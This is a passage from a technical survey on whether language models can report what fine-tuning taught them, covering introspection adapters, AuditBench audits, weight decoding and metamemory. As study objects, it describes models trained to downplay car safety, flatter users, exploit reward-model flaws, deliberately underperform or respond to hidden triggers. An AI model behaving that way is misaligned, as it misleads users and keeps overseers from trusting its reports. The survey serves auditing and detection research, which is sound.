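where *o*ᵢ is the item's value on attribute *i*, converted to a common scale. Suppose Macbeth has a weight of −60 for ceiling height and 20 for natural light, and two condos differ only in these. A condo with the highest value, 1, on both scores −40, and one with the lowest value, 0, on both scores 0. Macbeth therefore takes the dark condo with low ceilings.

The models saw 50 choices by each buyer but never the weights each buyer gave each attribute. The researchers then had the models make new choices and calculated which weights they were using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model to imagine making a choice and report only how heavily it weighed each attribute.

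The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so ordinary ideas about what buyers like cannot explain the reports. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their choices, because none of the choices were in the context window.

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54²). The experiment also does not show whether the models were reporting on themselves. Fifty examples of Macbeth's choices could teach a model that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, much as it would learn a fact about any character. That would still be explicit memory of a pattern no training sentence had stated, but the model could report it without examining its own decisions.

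### Predicting one's own answers better than another model can

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access to its own behaviour, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. They asked models to predict features of replies they had not yet given, such as the second character. If a model would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

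The researchers fine-tuned a model on 30,000 examples of such questions with the correct answers about its own behaviour. They fine-tuned a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model's behaviour. They tested both models on kinds of task left out of the training. If the examples were the only source of knowledge, the second model should have predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did.

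Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, which is generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More examples of Llama's behaviour would probably not have let GPT-4o predict it as well as Llama did, since GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

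Binder and colleagues then took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This fine-tuning also changed its replies to other prompts. Without further training in prediction, the model made predictions that matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%.

A model could succeed at this through what Binder and colleagues call self-simulation, in which it starts to compute the reply internally, then reports the second character instead of writing the reply out. This would explain its advantage over another model, which would compute a different reply. The model would also need no stored description of how it behaves.

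The failures in the study fit this account. Models could not predict the tone of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story, both of which depend on a long series of tokens. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether they would abandon an answer when asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own behaviour with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

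### Later tests of privileged access

Later results are mixed. Naphade and colleagues gave models no practice in prediction and found that a model generally predicted its own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). This test is weaker than the one in *Looking Inward* because the other models had no record of the behaviour to learn from.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task. A program finds odd behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompt to identify the cause. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the program renamed the two inputs *a* and *b*. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether such an edit would change a reply, each on its own behaviour and on the other's. Each model predicted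 the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. In a related experiment, models trained on their own behaviour did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only the transcript. Models may therefore learn to explain themselves by getting better at interpreting transcripts.

By contrast, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found evidence that models can describe behaviour they learned in training. They trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were missing. The correct answers in the training data described the model's behaviour before training, and a second part of the training objective kept its behaviour close to that, though it still drifted a little. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases. Without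 the second part of the objective, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

The researchers also copied activations from one run of the model into another. When this changed the model's answer, it tended to change the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second part. The explanation and the behaviour therefore seem to share much of their computation, which would let the explanation reflect changes in behaviour that no training example had described.

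### Recipes without five ingredients

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, studied a rule that bans an arbitrary list of ingredients. Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B on 900 dishes to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, and tested it on another 100.

Agarwal trained the model in two ways, by imitation and by reward. For imitation, Agarwal had the untrained model write the recipes, used a program to replace each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter, and then trained the model on the edited recipes. For reward, the model wrote eight recipes for a dish, and those that left out more of the five banned ingredients than the group's average counted as better. Neither method involved telling the model about a rule.

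In a variant of the reward method, Agarwal tried to teach the model that the rule applied only to itself, rewarding it for leaving out the ingredients when asked what it would use and for including them when asked what a chef would use. After training, the model included them almost everywhere.

The table shows the results for the four models, each asked four questions about every test dish.

| Measure | Untrained | Imitation | Reward | Reward by perspective |
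|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of what the model would use that contain none of the five (%) | 4.0 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 3.0 |
| Lists of what a chef would use that contain at least one of the five (%) | 93.0 | 35.7 | 13.7 | 91.0 |
| Banned ingredients that the model names as ones it would avoid (out of 5) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Answers that name at least one of the five after the question mentions the training (%) | 65.0 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 65.0 |

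Both methods taught the behaviour, but they also led the model to name fewer of the banned ingredients as ones it avoided. Agarwal had expected training by reward to preserve more of this ability than imitation, since the model has to find out what earns the reward, but it preserved less. A likely reason is that the reward depended only on whether the five words were absent, while imitation also gave the model whole recipes to copy. The second row of the table supports this, because the models trained by reward also stopped naming the ingredients when describing what a chef would use, so they had apparently learned to avoid the words in any context.

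A model trained only on recipes has never practised describing itself, so Agarwal added 20 examples in which a question about the model's habits was answered by naming all five ingredients. The score for ingredients named as avoided stayed at 0.16. The share of answers that named at least one ingredient after a mention of the training rose from 19% to 43%, and compliance fell from 90% to 78%. This amount of practice was not enough, but the examples made up only 2% of the training data and used five wordings, so more practice could still help.

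### Listing a rule and predicting a recipe

Agarwal also asked a model which ingredients it would use in a dish and compared the answer with the recipe it wrote. Across the five ingredients, 87.8% of the model's predictions about whether an ingredient would appear were correct. The best probe of the model's activations from before it started writing reached 83.8%, and always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient gives 77.4%. Agarwal concludes that the model can access its constraint and fails only when it has to list that constraint.

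Asking a model what it would put in a lasagne sets off much the same computation as asking it to write the recipe, so a trained habit can shape the answer directly. To list the ingredients it avoids, the model instead needs a description of what is missing across hundreds of dishes, and it has to write the words that training taught it to leave out. Similarly, an agent might say that it would release a finished change on Thursday or Monday, but fail to name Friday when asked which days are forbidden. A supervisor can use an agent's predictions about what it would do, but must first think of the case to ask about.

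However, the predictions behind the 87.8% figure almost certainly came from a model without a working constraint, such as the untrained one. The paper does not say which model made them, but garlic was missing from only 19% of that model's recipes. A model that leaves out all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes must leave out garlic at least that often. The predictions show that a model's list of ingredients usually agrees with its recipe.

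The trained models must also have predicted their own recipes well, but only because they rarely listed or used any of the five ingredients. The model trained by imitation named none of them in 89.7% of its lists and used none in 93.7% of its recipes. If both figures cover the same dishes, the lists and recipes agreed on all five ingredients in at least 83.4% of cases (89.7 + 93.7 − 100). A program that always answered "none of the five" would have been right for 93.7% of the recipes. Such accurate predictions repeat the behaviour in another form and do not show that the model can state the rule or reason from it.

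### What the reporting score measures

The untrained model has no constraint, so an accurate report would name no avoided ingredients. Yet it scored higher than both models that had learned the constraint, and the variant that ignored the constraint scored highest. The score therefore depends partly on how readily a model mentions common ingredients. The last row of the table has the same problem. When told in the question, falsely, that it had been trained to avoid certain ingredients, the untrained model named at least one of the five in 65% of its answers.

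Even a perfect report would not score five, because the model is asked which ingredients a traditional chef would use in the dish but it would leave out, and few dishes contain all five. In the recipes Agarwal used for the predictions, each ingredient was missing 65% of the time on average, so the average recipe contained about 1.75 of the five. If those recipes are a fair guide, a model that fully knew its rule would score closer to two than to five.

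The fall from 0.48 to 0.16 and 0.07 is still informative, because a model that could report its rule should have scored higher after training. But the experiment cannot show whether the model lacks knowledge of its rule or has that knowledge but cannot put it into words.

In a recognition test, the tester could number a list of banned and permitted ingredients and ask the model for the numbers of those it avoids, so that it never has to write "garlic". Suppose the trained model picks 70% of the banned ingredients and 20% of the permitted ones, and the untrained model picks 25% and 20%. The score due to training is then (70 − 20) − (25 − 20) = 45 percentage points. A score near zero would be much better evidence of implicit memory.

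Agarwal's study covers one small model from 2024, five ingredients and one wording per question, so it cannot establish how often models are unable to report a rule they learned in training. Its models may have failed where those of Betley and colleagues succeeded because "risky" is a single concept with a common name, whereas only the training connects garlic with sugar. The form of the question may also matter. Plunkett and colleagues' models learned random weights, which were just as arbitrary, but they only had to rate attributes of the items they were choosing between, while Agarwal's had to produce the items themselves.

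### Telling access from a plausible guess

A model can describe itself correctly without access to what it learned, because it may simply be describing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how much of a model's self-description goes beyond this general knowledge. They asked models to predict their own rates in different conditions on nine tests of behaviour, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. They also asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The study covered nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning.

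When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, compared with 0.16 for their predictions about AI agents in general. When they could see the exact test questions, these correlations rose to 0.24 and 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves correlated even more strongly with a model's behaviour, at 0.35. Newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves.

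On some of these tests, models could not have done much better, because nearly all models behave alike. On others, such as tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, most of the measurable variation was specific to the model, so there were distinctive facts about its own behaviour that a model could have known.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason why short-range prediction can succeed where self-description fails. The second character of a reply depends on a computation the model can carry out while answering, but a rate across hundreds of situations exists only as the combined result of many separate replies. To report such a rate, the model would need a stored description of its own behaviour, which ordinary training does little to encourage.

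The risk experiments avoid the problem of typical answers by training some models to seek risk and others to avoid it, and Plunkett and colleagues do so by choosing the preferences at random. The team with the Friday rule could likewise train a second copy of the agent on logs without Tuesday deployments, then check whether each copy can pick from a list the day missing from its training logs.

This test would establish explicit recall of the rule, but not privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with such access should also describe its internal state better than another model can from the same text. Another model that had read the logs might well notice the missing Fridays. The agent still counts as remembering the rule if its answer comes from what it stored and changes when that changes, just as it can remember the capital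 of Australia when others know it too.

Training a model on a record of its behaviour does not guarantee that it will describe its current behaviour accurately. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way. The models learned to predict the kinds of behaviour in the record, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their answers partly described how they used to act.

Asking about "you" also biased the answers. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. A supervisor who cannot test an agent directly would therefore do at least as well asking it what a typical AI agent would do as asking it about itself.

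## Training models to report what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuned models rarely report a learned behaviour when asked, so several groups have trained them to do so. The usual method is to fine-tune many copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, and then train a single adapter that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. If the adapter generalises, a developer can attach it to a new fine-tuned copy and ask what the fine-tuning changed.

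### One kind of change at a time

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) first tested a narrow case in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up its own topic, such as American basketball, whenever the prompt opened with a certain code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 copies and asked the other 100, "What topic were you trained on?" A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5. Copies of Qwen3 4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

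In a second experiment, each copy learned from 100 news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it, and a new adapter had to produce the headline. The adapter scored 4.22, compared with 1.00 for the copies without it.

Neither adapter worked on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as no adapter. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the code instead of the topic, and these got none of the 100 test copies right for any of the five models. They suggest that a copy can reveal its topic by starting to produce the behaviour, but that to name the code it would have to work backwards from whatever circuit recognises it. Wang, Engels and colleagues also found a model that responded to a trigger it could not report.

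### How an introspection adapter learns

Shenoy and colleagues wanted reports that carry over to new kinds of behaviour. For most experiments they used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They fine-tuned copies of it to show behaviours from eight categories, with 28 to 100 copies in each. Some copies play a harmful or helpful role, some follow a crude rule such as always choosing the cheapest house, and some mention tidal pools whatever the subject.

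One copy is trained to play down car safety problems. The researchers first instruct the original model to do this and collect its answers. They then fine-tune a fresh copy on the questions and answers, without the instruction. If a user asks about grinding brakes, this copy might reply that the repair can wait until the next service. Because the researchers know what they trained, they can write the correct report themselves, for example "I downplay car safety issues."

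They then attach the introspection adapter to the copy, ask a general question such as "Do you have any unsafe behaviors?", and adjust the adapter to make the correct report more likely. The loss is

*L*(*A*) = −E[log *p*(*y* | *x*; *M* ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ *A*)]

Here *M* is the original model, Δᵢ is the weight change that turned it into copy *i*, and *A* is the introspection adapter. The symbol ⊕ means adding a weight change to a model, *x* is the question, and *y* is the correct report. E is the average over all combinations of copy, question and report in the training set. Only *A* changes during this training.

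Suppose the mechanic's report has six tokens and the model initially gives each a probability of 20%. The loss is −6 ln 0.2 ≈ 9.7. If training raises each probability to 90%, the loss falls to about 0.6. In the same training step, the adapter may also have to make another copy answer a similar question with a sentence about tidal pools. The right answer can't be inferred from the question, so the adapter can succeed on both only by using the effect of Δᵢ on the model.

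### Preferring accurate reports to invented ones

An adapter trained this way has been trained only on correct reports, and it often invents behaviours for copies it has not seen. Shenoy and colleagues therefore added a second stage that uses the adapter's own mistakes. They set aside 10% of the copies before the first stage, had the adapter describe them, and asked a judge to score each description from 1 to 10. Statements that fit any assistant, such as "I try to be helpful", get 3 or 4, and descriptions of the wrong behaviour get 1 or 2.

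The researchers then paired each description that scored at least 7 with one that scored at least two points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. The adapter learns from these pairs by direct preference optimization, a standard method whose loss for one pair is

−log *σ*(*β*[log(*p*(*y*⁺) / *p*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻) / *p*₀(*y*⁻))])

where *y*⁺ is the better report and *y*⁻ the worse one. The model with the adapter now gives them probabilities *p*, and gave them *p*₀ before this stage. The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *β* sets how strongly the pair counts.

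For the mechanic, *y*⁺ might be the report about car safety and *y*⁻ an invented claim that it adds spelling mistakes. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the accurate report and halves that of the invented one, then with *β* = 1 the loss is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22. An adapter that went through this stage gave more accurate reports than one with the same training data that skipped it, both on new copies from the training categories and on quite different models. However, Shenoy and colleagues consider the larger model the most important change from the earlier method.

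### How often the reports are right

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 troubling behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. A language model agent questions each model using a tool, then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. With the introspection adapter as the tool, one of the guesses was right in 59% of cases. The next-best tool reached 53%, and the best of the earlier tools that examine a model's internals reached 44%.

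When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. This measure is lenient because a model that reports correctly only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of giving at least one correct report in 50 independent answers (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A developer who does not know the behaviour has to pick the correct report out of many wrong ones, as the investigating agent does.

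Larger models gain more from an adapter. With an adapter, the share of correct reports on new copies from the training categories rose from 37.7% for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion. The share stayed under 10% at every size without one.

More varied training also helped, up to a point. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behaviour categories from one to seven, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on new copies from those categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, its score rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off.

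Recognising a behaviour may be easier than recalling it, as with facts in the weights. In a further experiment, the researchers added yes-or-no questions to the adapter's training, and the model was then over 90% accurate at judging whether it had a named behaviour.

### Missing aims, older behaviours and false reports

One test model had learned 52 behaviours, all ways of exploiting flaws in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training). Over 100 questions, it reported 16 of these behaviours with the adapter and two without it. It never reported trying to get high scores, the aim that connects all 52. This may be because the adapter was trained on model copies that each had only one behaviour to report.

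Models also report a behaviour less often if they already had it before the adapter's training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours, including giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The models reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning added them after the adapter was trained, but in 8% and 10% when they had been present throughout. Without an adapter, the rates were zero.

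False reports are the most serious weakness for anyone relying on the method. When the adapter is attached to a model without any implanted behaviour, it tends to describe behaviours from its own training set. In one comparison, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported some form of underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not deliberately underperform. If one model in ten deliberately underperforms, a single such report raises the probability that a given model does so from 10% to only 19% (0.033 / 0.175). The two underperforming models' reports also got details wrong, naming subjects and conditions from the adapter's training examples.

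The copies used in training affect what the adapter reports. When Shenoy and colleagues added copies that play helpful roles, correct reports of harmful behaviour on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6% on average. An adapter trained only on agents that avoid deploying on some day of the week would probably name a day for any agent, including one that deploys every day, so its training would need to include agents with no such rule.

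### Side effects that nobody intended

In all these experiments, researchers chose a behaviour and then trained the model to have it. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations may instead want to know whether the training has made the model more willing to help with crimes. Any such change would be unintended, so nobody can write the correct report in advance.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) derived the reports from measured changes in behavior. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and gave them and their original models 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories. A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. If the original model averages 1.4 on cybercrime and the fine-tuned one averages 2.1, the shift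 is +0.7, and the adapter learns to report that the model has become riskier in this category.

They also redesigned the adapter. In a standard introspection adapter, the output of a layer with input *x* is

*h* = *W*₀*x* + Δ*h* + *BAx*

where *W*₀*x* comes from the original weights, Δ*h* from the fine-tuning, and *BAx* from the introspection adapter. The last term depends only on *x*, so within that layer the adapter cannot separate what fine-tuning added from what was there before. It does have some indirect information, because from the second layer on *x* already contains the effects of fine-tuning in earlier layers. The new design feeds *W*₀*x* and Δ*h* into the adapter as two separate inputs.

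Both kinds of adapter worked to some extent on models and safety categories left out of their training, and the new design generally did better. However, an adapter could do fairly well on such questions just by learning that fine-tuning usually weakens refusals. One useful control would compare its answers with those it gives when a different model's update is attached.

### Access or decoding

An adapter could produce a correct report in two ways. The fine-tuned copy may already represent its behaviour in a form close to words, so the adapter only has to get it to answer. Or the adapter may have learned from hundreds of labelled copies to match the effects of a weight change to a description. It would then be a decoder, and the copy may have had no information it could report. The difference matters because a decoder is likely to fail on changes unlike those it was trained on.

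The design of the method does not settle whether the network is reporting on itself. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) present their method as the reverse of the usual one because they train a separate reader and load frozen weight updates into it. But (*M* + Δ) + *A* and (*M* + *A*) + Δ are the same weights, so one can describe the resulting network either as a copy that reports on itself or as a reader with an update loaded.

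If the adapter brings out an ability the model already has, a very small adapter should be enough, and it should need little training. Shenoy and colleagues found some evidence for both. On Qwen3 14B, the simplest kind of adapter, applied to a single layer, achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed vector at layer 20 multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38. The vector is identical for every fine-tuned copy of the model, so the information about which behaviour to report must come from the copy. Training on only 40% of the behaviours did not lower the results on AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter does bring out an existing ability.

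A vector made without any training in self-description would be even better evidence. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a 2026 forum post, tried vectors that make Llama 3.3 70B play various roles. In a small test, the "spy" and "comedian" vectors matched or sometimes exceeded the introspection adapter's detection rate. But the post's example suggests another explanation. A copy trained to structure every explanation as a circular journey answered that it tries to make conversations feel like a journey and bring them full circle. This answer both describes the trained habit and displays it, and a judge may count either as a report.

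The results for behaviours the model had before the adapter was trained also favour access, because there is no later weight change for the adapter to decode. However, the 8% and 10% rates are low, and the zero rate they are compared with comes from models without an adapter. Ruling out lucky guesses would require attaching the same kind of adapter to a model that lacks the behaviour.

### Memorised copies and merged ones

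The adapter can also memorise the models it is trained on. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained adapters on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' copies of Qwen3 14B. The loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps because the adapter had learned to recognise individual copies. Its results on AuditBench peaked at about that point and then declined slightly.

Their remedy is to create new training copies by averaging the weights of two existing ones:

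*θ̃* = *λθ*ᵢ + (1 − *λ*)*θ*ⱼ

where *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. An average of the mechanic and the copy that mentions tidal pools tends to show some of both behaviours, so the correct report describes both. When merged copies made up 75% of the training examples, the share of correct answers on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%. These two figures imply an increase from about 15% to 20%, so most individual answers were still wrong.

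Boëlle and colleagues tested whether any added variety would help as much as merging by adding random noise to the weight changes or randomly rescaling them. On a benchmark of ordinary language tasks, noise made little difference and rescaling helped slightly, but merging helped more than either. On AuditBench, rescaling prevented the late decline without raising the peak. The adapter evidently benefits from examples in which a mixture of weight changes is paired with a mixture of descriptions. This is consistent with decoding, but an adapter that opens access could also benefit, because merging makes individual copies harder to memorise.

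### Reading an update without a hint

Chen and colleagues set a harder task by asking their reader what an update had changed without hinting at the subject. They trained the reader, based on Qwen3 14B, on updates from 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviours, and kept a fact only if the model could answer a question about it after the update but not before. When the reader made 100 attempts to describe each new update, at least one was correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours.

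The training included empty and random updates, for which the correct answer was that there was nothing to report, and the reader learned this quickly. The reader also used the content of real updates to some extent. Its loss on the correct description was 0.1255 lower per token with the right update loaded than with another update of the same type, so each token was about 13% more likely on average.

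The updates did store the facts despite the low score, because the updated model could answer a specific question about each one when the question named its subject. It could not come up with the subject unaided. Some of the questions that Shenoy and colleagues used do give a hint, such as asking for a harmful tendency or describing the type of task. These hints may partly explain why their rates are so much higher for a model of the same size.

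### Reading the weights as numbers

A decoder can work without running the copy. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights alone. Many pairs of matrices produce the same update, since *BA* = (*BR*)(*R*⁻¹*A*) for any invertible *R*, so it first converts each update to a standard form. *LoRAcles* (2026) uses language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. These models achieved state-of-the-art results on AuditBench and could sometimes name the trigger of a behaviour. Their performance rose steadily as the training set grew to 100,000 adapters, as expected of a decoder. They too invent reports, and they find only the most prominent changes.

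Decoding weights can work, but it seems to be hard. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to work out the outputs of networks with only about 2,000 parameters from their raw weights. When the model calculated a whole feed-forward block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at 45%, which a shortcut that ignored the block's weights could also reach. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99.0% when a program split the calculation into five passes and did the steps between them. The model could therefore read the weights but could not combine the operations in one pass. An introspection adapter avoids this difficulty because the fine-tuned copy itself carries out the computation.

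*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two approaches at recovering skill documents, the instruction files that agents use, from adapters. The table gives the percentage of a document's key instructions that each method recovered. As a control, the researchers repeated each test with another skill's adapter. The last row comes from a separate set of 41 skills.

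| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Feed the weights to a trained writer (8B) | 20.9 | 23.1 |
| Look up words and similar instructions from the weights | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| Run the adapter with a trained writer on top | 38.7 | 1.5 |
| Run the adapter and add looked-up text | 43.7 | 1.3 |
| Run an adapter trained only on behaviour | 1–2 | 8.3 |

The first method did no better with the right adapter than with the wrong one, so its 20.9% reflects what skill documents have in common. Running the adapter worked much better, but only for adapters made from the document's text. It worked best with adapters trained to recite the document, where the writers recovered 72% to 92% of the instructions on the main set of skills. The writer recovered almost nothing from adapters trained only on answers shaped by the document. Those adapters still gave the model 47% to 58% of the benefit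 of having the document in its context. They fit the pattern of implicit memory, because they held information that changed behaviour but that the writer could not recover.

The failure may partly reflect the writer's training, which used no adapters of this kind. A writer trained on 45 of them recovered about 7% of the instructions and memorised its training examples. The introspection adapter also had an easier task, because it had to name one habit in a sentence, often with a common concept such as flattery, whereas a skill document contains many specific instructions. The models that Agarwal trained to avoid five ingredients had a similar problem, because no single word covers the list.

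Another language model can sometimes describe a change that the fine-tuned model can't report itself. Swadha and colleagues trained two adapters on a household game with an arbitrary extra step, such as checking the inventory just before the winning move. An agent that compared how the original and adapted models played stated the right rule in 10 of 12 sessions. Agents that saw only expert demonstrations or only the original model never did. The successful agent learned the rule from the adapted model's behavior, as a supervisor would in an indirect test.

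### Telling the two apart

The evidence favours access most clearly when a behaviour has a familiar name, because one fixed vector can then elicit reports of many different behaviours, and it favours decoding when adapters fail on new kinds of change or borrow details from their training examples. Both can also operate together, with the copy supplying a general concept and the adapter supplying the wording.

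To test whether the adapter gives a model access to what it learned or decodes the weight changes, an experimenter could train several copies to show the same new behaviour, using very different data and training methods. If the adapter gives access, its reports should match the behaviour however it was trained. If it decodes weight changes, its reports should get worse as those changes become less like the ones in its training. The experimenter could also weaken the behaviour by altering a copy's activations and check whether the report weakens too. Guo, Ruis and colleagues found such a link for explanations of multiple-choice answers.

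To have explicit memory, the copy must also be able to reason from what it reports. One could test this by asking the mechanic copy, with the adapter attached, whether a driver with worn brakes should trust its advice. If the copy reports that it plays down safety problems but still recommends its own advice, it has learned to recite a description without drawing the conclusion that follows from it.

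## Knowing whether something is stored before recalling it

A person who cannot recall an acquaintance's name may still feel sure of knowing it. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. It is an example of metamemory, the ability to judge what one's memory holds without first recalling it. Agents need such judgments because recall takes time and can fail. Before answering a question, an agent has to decide whether to rely on its weights, search its records or admit that it does not know.

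### Monitoring and control

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested the accuracy of feelings of knowing in two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants. When participants could not recall an answer, they predicted whether they would recognise it, and then took a recognition test. Their predictions were fairly accurate, so they had some information about answers they could not recall.

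A feeling of knowing depends partly on fragments of the answer and on how familiar the question seems, so it can arise without direct access to the stored item. Either cue can mislead. In *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016) found that a familiar background raised people's feeling-of-knowing ratings, although it is poor evidence that they know a particular answer.

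Nelson and Narens (1990) separated monitoring (judging what memory holds) from control (acting on that judgment). *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes an experiment linking the two, in which people searched their memory longer before giving up on items they were more likely to recall.

An agent can be good at monitoring or control without being good at both. For example, the software team's agent has good monitoring but poor control if it correctly judges that its notes contain rules about deployment, then deploys without opening them. An agent that searches its notes before every action needs no monitoring, but many of its searches will be useless. If a search finds nothing, the agent also can't tell whether no rule exists or the search missed it.

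### Sensitivity and bias

The simplest way to score an agent's judgments about whether it knows an answer is to count how many are right, but an agent that knows most of the answers can score well by usually saying yes. Suppose three agents each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a tester asks them in separate conversations whether they know each answer. Any of them could get 90 of these judgments right by saying yes every time.

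| Agent | Says yes, of the 90 it answers correctly | Says yes, of the 10 it gets wrong | Judgments that are right | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 (90%) | 9 (90%) | 82 | 0 |
| B | 72 (80%) | 2 (20%) | 80 | 1.68 |
| C | 86 (96%) | 5 (50%) | 91 | 1.70 |

Agent A is right more often than agent B, but its judgments are worthless, because it says yes equally often whether or not it can answer. Agent B's judgments do separate the two groups of questions. Signal detection theory measures this separation, called sensitivity, with

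*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

where *H* is the hit rate, the proportion of yes judgments among questions the agent answers correctly, and *F* is the false alarm rate, the same proportion among questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has this proportion of the area to its left. For agent B, Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, so *d′* is 1.68.

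Agent C has nearly the same sensitivity as agent B but a stronger bias, or general inclination, toward saying yes, which raises both its hits and its false alarms. A developer can change an agent's bias by telling it to be more or less cautious, but better sensitivity requires better information about what it knows.

When an agent gives a confidence level instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen question the agent answers correctly gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes sensitivity from calibration, which is how well confidence matches the actual success rate. An agent that gave 90% for every question in the example would be perfectly calibrated but have no sensitivity.

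### Training a model to judge what it knows

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they knew the answer. The models mostly knew which answers they knew. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) measured such judgments with *d′* to exclude the effect of bias. They asked each model trivia questions, such as which city David Soul comes from, and asked in a separate context whether it knew the answer.

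Gemini 3 Flash answered 92.7% of the questions correctly. When asked whether it knew the answer, it responded yes for 96.3% of them. These responses matched its results 90.7% of the time, less than the 92.7% it would have reached by always responding yes. The published figures imply that it responded yes for about 97% of the questions it answered correctly and 88% of those it got wrong. Its *d′* was therefore only 0.68, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

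Park and colleagues then trained five small open models with a method called ESMA. In each round, a program makes many copies of the model and adds small random changes to each copy's weights. Each copy answers every question and, separately, answers yes or no to whether it knows the answer. It earns 2 points for a correct answer with a yes, 0 for a wrong answer with a yes, and 1 for any answer with a no. The program then shifts the original model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

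The reward has to depend on correct answers too. If only accurate judgments earned points, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering every question wrong and always saying that it did not know.

| Model | *d′* before → after | Correct answers before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 42.9 → 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 35.7 → 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 50.4 → 60.7 |
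| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 → 0.92 | 46.5 → 55.6 |
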